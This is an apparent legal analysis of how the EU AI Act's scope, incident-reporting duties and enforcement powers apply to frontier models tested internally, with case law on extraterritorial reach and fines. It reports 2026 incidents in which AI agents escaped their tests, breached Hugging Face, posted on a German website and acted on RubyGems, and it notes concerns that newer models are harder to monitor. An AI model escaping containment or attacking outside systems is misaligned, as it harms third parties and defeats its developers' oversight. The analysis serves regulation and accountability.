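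The Commission has a better reply if one of the models was already on sale, because the exemption ends once a model reaches the market. If customers in the EU could use GPT-5.6 Sol by July, OpenAI could not rely on the exemption for that model's part in the test. This is one reason it matters legally that OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to a model it never released.

A developer that loses the exemption falls under the Act only if it also meets one of the conditions in Article 2(1), such as placing the model on the market, and the Commission would have to show that it did. An exempt developer must still comply with other EU law, including data protection rules, while it tests.

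### Research with a scientific purpose

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption can continue after the developer starts using the model. Because of the word "sole", a model with any other purpose is not exempt. Mythos Preview could not qualify, since Anthropic built it as a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A model that a laboratory trained only to study how hacking ability emerges might qualify.

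Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the developer releases the result or puts it into service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo looks at REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research relates to developing a product or further developing a substance, and it can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. Pistillo derives two criteria from this distinction, the research's scale and purpose.

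By these criteria, scientific research would include work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, in order to study it. It would also include research into the computations inside a model, if the researchers are not trying to improve a product. Work on training methods that fix weaknesses in a company's current systems, or on using its processors more efficiently, would be product-oriented.

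Pistillo accepts that neither scale nor purpose is a fully reliable criterion for scientific research. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on a vast scale, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not mention scale when it describes scientific research. Purpose can also be ambiguous, because a company may use a theoretical finding to design its next model. Because the exemption covers systems "or" models, a developer might also argue that placing an ordinary commercial model inside a system built only for research exempts both. A court would probably resist this reading because it would make the word "sole" almost meaningless.

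A cyber evaluation of a model that the developer intends to sell is product-oriented, because the results help the company decide whether and how to release it. OpenAI's "internal research model" is harder to classify, because the label may only mean that OpenAI had no plans to sell the model. If OpenAI used it to help build commercial successors, the model would not meet Pistillo's test.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish their models and code with their papers may be subject to the Act, even though lawmakers committed not to interfere with science.

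### Purely internal processes

Under Recital 97, the duties for GPAI models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

Both conditions can be hard for a cyber model to meet. If a cloud company uses its own model to find flaws in the service it sells, the process is arguably essential to that service. A test in a closed environment would normally meet both conditions, but if an agent breaks into a hosting platform and reaches users' personal data, it affects their right to data protection.

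The Commission could argue that a developer in this position loses the carve-out and must comply with the duties for models. However, the recital describes a situation in which the duties do not apply, which does not mean that they apply in every other situation. The Commission's GPAI Guidelines slightly support its argument, because they list use for certain internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But an accident during a test is hard to describe as an internal process.

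### Pistillo's argument for covering internal use

Pistillo argues that a developer can place a model on the market merely by using it internally. In the version of May 2026, his argument has five steps:

1. The models that leading developers use internally are usually GPAI models, and often the most capable they have. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones.
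2. A model needs tools, permissions and some form of interface to do useful work, so the developer builds it into an AI system.
3. When the developer makes this system available to its own staff, it puts the system into service, because the Act's definition includes supply "for own use in the Union".
4. Under Recital 97, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
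5. Article 2(1)(a) then covers the developer as the provider of the model, unless the exemption for scientific research applies.

The factual steps in this argument seem sound, and the European Commission also regards most AI agents as AI systems. Few developers would give their engineers a model with no software around it, so on this argument most internal use would be enough.

The step from the system to the model is more open to challenge. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for systems, and a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo himself relies on this principle when discussing Recital 109, which appears to exempt more research than Article 2(6) does. He could reasonably reply that Recital 97 only explains what placing a model on the market means, but this gives "placing on the market" a meaning far from the ordinary one.

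He also argues that if the Act excluded internal GPAI models and the systems that contain them, it would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. A court could mostly avoid this by holding that the Act covers the system but not the model, although the duties that matter for cyber risk would then not apply.

Pistillo also considers whether making a model available for use in the developer's own business could count directly as placing it on the market. An EU regulation on deforestation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. But he acknowledges that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's *Blue Guide*, under which a company that makes a product for its own use does not place it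 on the market.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the earlier version, states that internal deployment of a model or a system triggers the Act, whereas Pistillo's May text makes that general statement only about systems.

### Whether the use is in the Union

The argument is weakest where it depends on use "in the Union", a phrase that Pistillo says courts could interpret in different ways. If a developer in San Francisco gives an internal coding agent to engineers in its Dublin office, that is use in the Union on any sensible reading, and Pistillo's own example is access for staff in EU offices. If only staff in the United States can use the agent, the developer is not using it in the Union, and the argument fails.

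Many large developers have European offices, so the argument could apply to a good number of unreleased models. But a developer could easily avoid this by denying European staff access to its most capable models, and one with a dangerous cyber model might limit access for security reasons anyway. The duty to protect European hospitals from a model would then depend on whether a few employees could use it, which has little to do with how dangerous it is.

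The developer might instead share only the agent's research results with colleagues in Dublin. Pistillo thinks this could bring the system under the output rule. The model would not be covered, because Recital 97 requires the system to be on the market or in service, and using its output does not meet that requirement.

The Commission could try to argue that OpenAI was using its agents in Germany, because they posted messages on a German website for more than seven weeks. This argument is unconvincing because the Act defines putting into service as supply for a system's "intended purpose", and OpenAI described the episode as misalignment, meaning that the agents behaved in ways it had not intended. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent which escapes from a test has been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny.

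The Hugging Face case could depend on whether OpenAI employees in the EU were already using the unreleased model in their work before July. If they were, OpenAI had arguably put the system built around it into service. On Pistillo's argument, the model would then have been on the market, and the exemption for testing before release would no longer have covered it.

### When the safety duties begin

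Article 55 and the Code of Practice seem to contradict the exemption for testing. Under the Code, signatories assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including development before it reaches the market. The European Commission told Soares that the obligations apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

Pistillo warns against confusing the question of whether the Act covers a model with that of what the provider of a covered model had to do before releasing it. The lifecycle language makes the provider's duties before release clear, but it leaves open when a developer first becomes bound by the Act.

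The Commission appears to think the duties bind a developer during training if it intends to sell the model in the Union. This is consistent with its expectation that developers will notify it of some models before the main training run begins. This reading would also allow the AI Office to act while a model is dangerous. But a developer could object that it does not become a provider until the model reaches the market, and that under Article 3(63) a research model is not a GPAI model before then.

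Alternatively, the duties could apply retrospectively. A developer that released a model in November would have to show that it had assessed the risks since the start of training, or be in breach from the day of release. This reading gives effect to both Article 55 and Article 2(8). It also gives developers a reason to comply before release, since they cannot later carry out an evaluation that was due six months earlier. Its drawback is that the AI Office has no power over a model that is never released.

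A company might also owe these duties because its earlier models are on sale. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of models with systemic risk, and does not expressly limit this to models they have already sold. On a broad reading, OpenAI's duties as the provider of its current models would include taking care when testing the next one. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which may reflect this reasoning. But the exclusion in Article 3(63) is again an obstacle to this reading.

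The obstacle does not arise if the tested model shares its main training run with one already on sale. In the Commission's view they would be one model, so testing a later version would mean testing a model already on the market. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model it was selling in the EU, OpenAI would already have had duties for it, whatever its internal name. For a model from a new training run, the retrospective reading is the most convincing.

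### Which incidents a provider must report

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to DLA Piper (2025), serious incidents include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. An AI system must have caused the harm directly or indirectly. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

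The Hugging Face breach is the most likely of OpenAI's incidents to qualify, because the Commission also counts some cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, 2026) think OpenAI had to report it, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. OpenAI's position on RubyGems is easier to defend if its agents did only harmless tasks there. If they tried to exploit a flaw, it is still unclear whether a four-day suspension of registrations amounts to serious harm.

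Nobody has demonstrated theft or measurable damage on the German site. The Next Web notes that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that has no concrete consequences. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which the vague definition leaves room for. This is unfortunate, because an episode that does little damage can still reveal that a developer is losing control of its agents.

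OpenAI's report on Hugging Face does not prove that the Act applied. A company may report an incident as a precaution, and, according to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The reporting system also depends on the developer noticing the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, revealed the activity on RubyGems and the German site.

US state laws have a different gap, which is in incident reporting. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois require developers to report four categories of incident, three of which involve actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach meets this test. However, California's law covers internal use more clearly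 than the AI Act does. Pistillo notes that it expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

### The Commission's argument from effects

According to Bot Mutiny, a Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This argument does not depend on training runs or staff access. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Regnier similarly said, in an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, that the EU could enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the internal market.

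The argument is somewhat persuasive as policy. Pistillo suggests that the law may treat scientific research more leniently because controlled conditions limit the harm from accidents. The same reasoning could explain the exemption for testing, but it no longer holds once an agent has attacked another company. Hugging Face's European customers also suffered the same harm a released model could have caused.

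Scannell nevertheless told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how the AI Office can use its powers over models that developers are still testing. He traces the difficulty to the Act's origin as product legislation, which uses the concepts of placing on the market and putting into service.

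Four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do not cover the research, testing or development phase and leave Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express. One of them, Brando Benifei, led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. But he also told Soares that the AI Office can restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". His view carries some weight because he helped write the Act, though a court would rely more on its wording.

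The comparison with a virus does not help the Commission much. The EU regulates laboratory work with genetically modified micro-organisms through a separate directive on their contained use, not through the rules for selling products. The directive requires laboratories to take precautions and report accidents. Lawmakers have passed no equivalent law for companies that test AI models.

### Effects in EU case law

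In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the Court of Justice considered whether European competition law applied to producers from Finland, Canada, the United States and other countries that had coordinated the prices they charged European customers. The producers argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over agreements made elsewhere. The Court rejected this because they had implemented their agreement by selling at the coordinated prices in the common market. It did not decide whether effects in Europe would have been enough to give the Commission jurisdiction without those sales.

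The Court went further in *Intel* (2017), accepting that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the Union. Intel had paid the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to delay or cancel laptops containing a rival's processors, and argued that these arrangements had too little connection with Europe. The Court assessed the payments as part of Intel's overall strategy to keep its rival out of the market.

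This judgment is the most useful one for the Commission. A cyberattack on a platform with European customers has an immediate effect in the Union. A developer that tests offensive skills can foresee that an agent might cause harm if it escaped, and the episodes in May made this easier to foresee by July. Whether the effect was substantial would depend on how many European customers the breach affected and how badly. The activity on a dormant German website would probably not meet the requirement of a substantial effect.

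However, *Intel* and *Wood Pulp* concerned whether the Union could apply its competition rules to companies and agreements abroad. Those rules prohibit agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition within the internal market, and abuses of a dominant position there, whether or not the company has placed a product on that market. But Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act requires the developer to have placed a model on the Union market. The case law suggests that the Union could pass a law on escaped models without exceeding its jurisdiction, but not that it has done so.

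The rest of Article 2 also counts against the Commission's reading. The output rule is based on consequences in the Union, but lawmakers limited it to AI systems. The rule would have little purpose if any effect on the EU market were enough for the Act to apply. A court would also hesitate to uphold a heavy fine for breaching a condition that is not in the text.

The third case, *Air Transport Association of America* (*ATAA*, 2011), supports the narrower claim that the EU can require a developer that sells a model in Europe to have assessed its risks during training in California. US airlines had challenged the inclusion of aviation in the EU's emissions trading scheme, which counted the emissions of a whole flight to or from a European airport, even over the Atlantic. The Court upheld the scheme because the aircraft were physically in the Union when they landed or took off, and the EU could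 attach conditions to that. It can similarly attach conditions to the sale of a model in Europe, which supports the retrospective reading of Article 55.

But an airline that never flew to Europe owed nothing under the scheme, even though its emissions also affected Europe's climate. The Commission might reply that an escaped agent is like a plane that landed in Europe. However, the airlines chose to fly there as part of their business, whereas OpenAI intended to keep its agents inside the test.

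Effects in the EU are therefore a poor substitute for the market condition, but they could influence a court where the facts leave room for doubt. If the research model shared a training run with a product on sale, or if European staff were using it, harm to customers in the EU would be a good reason to interpret the Act as covering the model. Bloomberg reports that proceedings are planned, and they could depend more on these facts than on the break-in.

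The Commission would have a much weaker case if the developer had no models on sale in the EU and no staff there. If an AI agent escaped from such a company's tests and shut down a hospital in Lisbon, the Commission would have to rely almost entirely on the effects in the EU to argue that the Act applied, and it would probably lose.

The hospital could still turn to other laws, but they may not help it recover its losses. Gori told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it is enough for an AI developer to say that it did not want the incident to happen, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it. The four members of Parliament want the EU to revive its plans for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold providers accountable. Benifei, interviewed in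 *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), also discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive. New liability rules could help the hospital after an attack and give developers a reason to be careful, but they would not by themselves allow the AI Office to inspect a test before an agent escaped.

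## Enforcing the Act against a provider outside the Union

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, and it does so through the AI Office. It can request information, evaluate a model, demand changes or withdrawal, and impose fines. These powers apply to providers, so a developer that has never placed such a model on the Union market can ignore the Commission's requests without breaking the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI are providers because they sell some models in the Union, even if they withhold others.

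### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess its compliance. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

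According to Mondaq, the AI Office can also send "simple" requests about some AI systems, and companies do not have to answer them. GPAI providers, however, must comply with any request made under Article 91, and the Commission can fine them under *Article 101* if they do not.

The Commission may want information about a model that OpenAI has never released. Article 91 refers to the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which suggests that OpenAI only has to answer questions about models it has placed on the market. But the Commission can also ask for whatever it needs to check OpenAI's compliance. It could reasonably ask whether the unreleased model came from the same training run as a model on the market, or whether employees in the EU used it, because OpenAI's duties could depend on the answers. It would struggle to justify demanding full test results if neither was true.

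In competition cases, the EU courts usually let the Commission decide which information it needs, but they expect it to explain why. In 2016 the CJEU annulled an information request to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission's explanation was too vague. A request about an unreleased model would probably have to name the suspected breach and show how the model is relevant to it.

### Alerts and complaints

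The scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a GPAI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and a contact point for the provider. It can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

The panel could issue an alert about a withheld model, because its experts can rely on published tests and Article 90 does not expressly require the model to be on sale in the Union. But an alert only allows the Commission to use its other powers, which still depend on there being a provider. The Commission would most likely designate the model as posing a systemic risk, which has few legal consequences for a developer the Act does not cover.

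Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission has launched a tool that lets people who work for technology companies report illegal conduct confidentially. If nobody in Europe can use a model, it has no European customers who could complain, so an employee of the developer may be the Commission's best source.

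### Evaluating the model

If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what this means in practice. The Commission may ask for the model's parameters, for access to the computers that host it, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logs that would record the tests, and the provider must not impose technical limits that materially hinder the tests. The Commission may appoint outside experts but must consider their independence, including any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

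These rules could matter for a model that a developer sells in two versions. If Fable 5.2 is on the Union market and the Commission treats Mythos 5.2 as the same model, the Commission could also evaluate Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic would then have to let officials test abilities that it withholds from most customers, or risk a fine. If no model from that training run is on the Union market, the Commission can only ask for access, as it did in its talks with Anthropic about Mythos Preview.

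Even when Article 92 applies, the Commission cannot enter a data centre in Virginia and copy the model's parameters, so it depends on the provider's cooperation. The US government could forbid the provider to cooperate, since its order of June 2026 covered foreign governments as well as companies. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and a provider that obeyed its own government would have a serious argument that it had done neither. The Commission could reply that the provider was free to stop selling the model in the Union.

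### Mitigation, commitments and withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its documentation, copyright and representation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not do as requested.

The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A provider that delays access to its model therefore delays any such request. Without an evaluation, the Commission can still fine a provider for breaching its safety duties, but the fine itself would not make the model safer.

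A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. This may be the Commission's most useful power over conduct abroad, because a company can promise things the Commission might be unable to order. OpenAI could, for example, offer to test all its unreleased models for hacking ability on computers with no internet connection, wherever those computers are. If OpenAI broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

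Ordering a developer to withdraw a model that was never on the Union market would change nothing. If a US developer announced a European release, the Commission could try to act before the release. Its implementing regulation allows it to order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence of a breach. However, lawyers disagree about whether a developer has any duties before release that it could breach. A provider could also argue that the Commission exceeded its authority in adopting this rule, because Article 101 only allows it to regulate the procedure for fines and does not mention interim measures.

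### Orders with worldwide effect

The Commission might want a developer to stop selling a dangerous model everywhere, because criminals could steal it from a customer in Texas and use it to attack Europe. *Google v CNIL*, a 2019 judgment of the CJEU, suggests that the Commission could not order this. The French data protection authority, CNIL, had told Google to remove certain links about individuals from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its versions for EU countries, and CNIL fined it €100,000.

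The CJEU held that EU law did not require Google to remove the links worldwide. Many countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, or they balance it differently against the public's interest in information, and the court found no sign that EU lawmakers had intended the right to apply outside the Union. Google still had to remove the links throughout the EU and seriously discourage people there from reaching them through other versions of its search engine.

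The court accepted that legislation imposing worldwide obligations could be justified, because links visible abroad could have immediate and substantial effects on a person in the Union. It also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after balancing the rights involved. It based the limit on the wording of the law, and the AI Act's wording is clearer on this point. "Making available on the market" means the Union market, so the Commission cannot stop sales in Texas by ordering a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

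Mitigation measures could reach further, into how a provider protects its model outside the Union. If the model is on sale in the Union, the Commission could require better protection for parameters stored on servers in Iowa, for example, because a thief who copied them there could use them against European targets. The provider would have to change its conduct in the United States, but only as a condition of selling in Europe, much like the airlines that had to account for emissions over the Atlantic.

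### Calculating a fine

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical provider with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million rather than €3 million.

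Some press reports mention a higher ceiling, such as *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, which gives 7% of turnover as the maximum fine under the Act. That would be €2.1 billion for the provider in the example, but this ceiling applies to prohibited practices such as social scoring, not to breaches of the rules on models.

For a fast-growing company, the maximum fine depends heavily on which year counts as "preceding". In competition law it is the year before the decision, not the year before the breach. If the same approach applies here, a provider whose turnover grew from €12 billion at the time of the breach to €30 billion by the time of the decision would face a maximum fine of €900 million instead of €360 million.

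The Commission would rarely impose the maximum fine. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality, and any commitments the provider has made, including those in the Code of Practice. A provider that gave one incomplete answer and soon corrected it could expect a much smaller fine than a provider that sold a cyber model for a year without assessing its risks.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The CJEU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

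The Commission cannot fine a developer for failing to assess the risks of a model that the Act does not cover. But it could fine a company that sells other models in the Union for giving a misleading answer to a lawful question about the withheld model. The maximum fine would depend on the company's worldwide turnover, including what it earns from the withheld model in the United States.

### The authorised representative

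Article 54 requires a foreign GPAI provider to appoint an authorised representative in the Union, whom the Commission can contact. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why.

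A representative makes it easier for the Commission to get documents from a provider but not to collect fines. The representative may be a small firm with many clients, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine only providers. If a provider never appoints a representative, the Commission can request that it do so and then fine it, but the Commission has to write to an address abroad.

A developer that keeps one model out of the Union may have a representative for its other models, but the representative is unlikely to hold documents about the withheld model.

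### Assets, revenue and other models in the Union

Under the EU treaties, a Commission decision that fines a company is enforceable in every member state, and national authorities check only that the decision is authentic. The Commission can then use that state's ordinary debt-collection procedures.

If the provider with €30 billion in turnover refused to pay a fine of €900 million, the Commission could pursue its European bank accounts, its shares in an Irish subsidiary and any money that European customers owe it. Money owed to the subsidiary would be harder to reach, because the subsidiary is a separate company. Competition law treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking, but Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to the provider.

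Most large companies pay fines because they want to keep selling in Europe. If the provider earned €4 billion a year in the Union, it would hardly abandon that business to avoid a single €900 million fine. If it earned only €200 million a year there, the fine would equal four and a half years of European revenue, and the provider might prefer to leave and take its assets with it.

*Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Meta declined to officially release some of its Llama models in the EU after a dispute over data protection law. It notes that the EU gained only restricted access, and that users can easily get around the restriction.

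The Commission has more contact with a provider that sells other models in the Union, and more chances to question it. But it could not order the withdrawal of a compliant chatbot to punish its provider for withholding a cyber model. Measures under Article 93 must be necessary and appropriate, and a court would expect them to address a problem with the chatbot itself.

The Commission has a little more leverage over a provider that has signed the Code of Practice. A signatory has described in writing how it assesses risks, so it can't easily deny falling short of its own standards. However, a company can leave the Code.

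### Collecting a fine in the United States or China

If the provider has no assets in Europe, the Commission would have to collect the fine elsewhere. American courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, but they have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties. California has adopted a uniform law on foreign money judgments that expressly excludes fines. A Commission fine would still be a penalty even if the CJEU upheld it.

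A dispute between Yahoo and two French anti-racism groups shows how American judges see such penalties. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its US website and threatened a penalty for each day of delay. Yahoo asked the American courts to declare the order unenforceable. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 2006, and the judges behind one of the main opinions considered it extremely unlikely that any California court would enforce the penalty.

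Chinese courts can recognise a foreign judgment under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, but they can refuse if it conflicts with China's sovereignty, security or public interest. A fine imposed by the European Commission would have little chance of being enforced there. Chinese law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer could cite this rule as a reason not to answer an information request.

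A fine may not work against a company that has no reason to pay it. For example, Cerqueira Da Costa reports that five EU regulators have fined Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, about €100 million in total for breaching data protection law, and that it has refused to pay or to delete the data.

### DeepSeek and downloadable models

After the Chinese developer DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, according to CEPS. Italy banned the app within 72 hours. But anyone could still download the parameters of DeepSeek's models, including from Hugging Face, and run them without the app.

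DeepSeek's position is almost the reverse of Anthropic's with Mythos Preview. If DeepSeek offers a model for download in the Union, it has probably placed the model on the market and has a provider's duties, but it has little in Europe that the Commission could threaten. Anthropic has a large European business to protect, but the Act may impose no duties on it for a model that it withholds.

Cerqueira Da Costa argues that companies comply with EU law to gain access to the market, and that they lose this motive when they give their models away and earn nothing in Europe. He reports that 88% of Chinese open-source models are accessible in the EU, but only 12% of them come with basic information about their training data. These figures come from a review of public information, not from a regulator, but they suggest that many developers have not taken the Act's rules very seriously. His argument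 applies less well to DeepSeek, which has some European business to lose through its app and paid API.

An order to withdraw a downloadable model would also come too late, because DeepSeek could delete its own files but could not stop other people from using the copies they already have. CEPS therefore considers a representative of little use once a model's parameters are circulating, and recommends putting duties on platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub. That would be more practical than pursuing a developer in Hangzhou, since the platforms have European users and, in some cases, European offices. It would not remove copies that people share directly with each other.

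A downloadable cyber model as capable as Mythos would therefore be much harder for the Commission to regulate than Mythos itself. Its developer would have all the duties of a provider, but if the developer had no business in Europe, the Commission would have almost no practical way to enforce them.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had told the Commission about their testing incidents before making them public, according to the officials quoted in The Indian Express. This was just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

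The AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) dates them to 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents GPAI providers, so he may have seen the requests, and 29 August may be when they became public.

According to Mondaq, the requests came in two sets. One concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about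 their safety duties.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

The dates of the requests about the incidents are uncertain. Bloomberg also places them in October, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying, during a visit to Lisbon, that specific questions about the incidents had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. She said the companies had already answered an earlier request about outside testing and monitoring, so the October reports may have described an earlier, more general request.

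Virkkunen's reasons for asking again were that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor. The answers about the EU could help the Commission establish jurisdiction, and the answers about changes could show whether any failings continued after August.

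Both companies replied on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not yet announced any proceedings.

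Opening proceedings would begin the procedure that can lead to a fine. The Commission could open them without having found a breach or decided whether the Act covers incidents during testing. It can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

Timing could still be a problem for the Commission. Both companies had disclosed their incidents by the end of July, before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. They could argue that it cannot punish them for earlier conduct. The Commission could reply that their duties had applied since August 2025, but its case would be stronger if it showed that an inadequate risk assessment had continued after it gained that power.

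The Commission would also have to show that Anthropic acted intentionally or negligently. KultureGeek reports that Claude had internet access because Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic could blame Irregular, but the Commission might answer that a careful developer would check that the model had no internet access before testing its hacking skills.

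### Staff and the division of work

The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. AP reports that the Commission added 38 people when enforcement began. The office also handles AI policy and supervises many AI systems. Using deep access to evaluate a cyber model would take specialists whom the developers also want to hire. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and Mätzler notes that the office has a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. MEP Brando Benifei told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough to match the risks.

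A shortage of staff makes the AI Office more dependent on what companies tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, which points out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

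The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office in Brussels more to supervise. The Office now supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, as well as most systems that a company builds on its own model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions that include certain products already covered by EU safety law, some high-risk systems, and systems for law enforcement and border management. National authorities supervise these, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

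If the French police used Claude Security to investigate crimes, for example, a national authority would supervise the product and the AI Office would supervise only the model. The national authority could not evaluate the model, but it could ask the Commission to use its powers.

The AI Office's inspection powers do not extend to models. If the Office inspected a US company's Dublin premises while investigating an AI system, it might find documents about a withheld model, but the most useful documents are likely to be in California.

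### Pressure from the United States

Articles 91, 93 and 101 allow the Commission to use these powers but do not oblige it to. An EU official told AFP anonymously that the Union might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology. Bloomberg reports that proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI could increase tension with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms.

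The Commission has fined American technology companies billions of euros under other laws despite this pressure, so the official's remark does not mean the Commission will do nothing. It may, however, prefer binding commitments to a large fine, because a company can accept them without admitting a breach and the US government would find them harder to attack.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November US midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global AI rules with Congress but expects this to take time, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Trump remains president and can still answer a European fine with trade measures, so the election is unlikely to make the decision on Anthropic and OpenAI much easier.

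## Getting to test a model that is withheld from Europe

In September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ENISA ran the first publicly confirmed test of a Mythos model by an EU body. It was able to do so because Anthropic agreed to the test, after long negotiations in which the US government also had a say.

### Demanding access and asking for it

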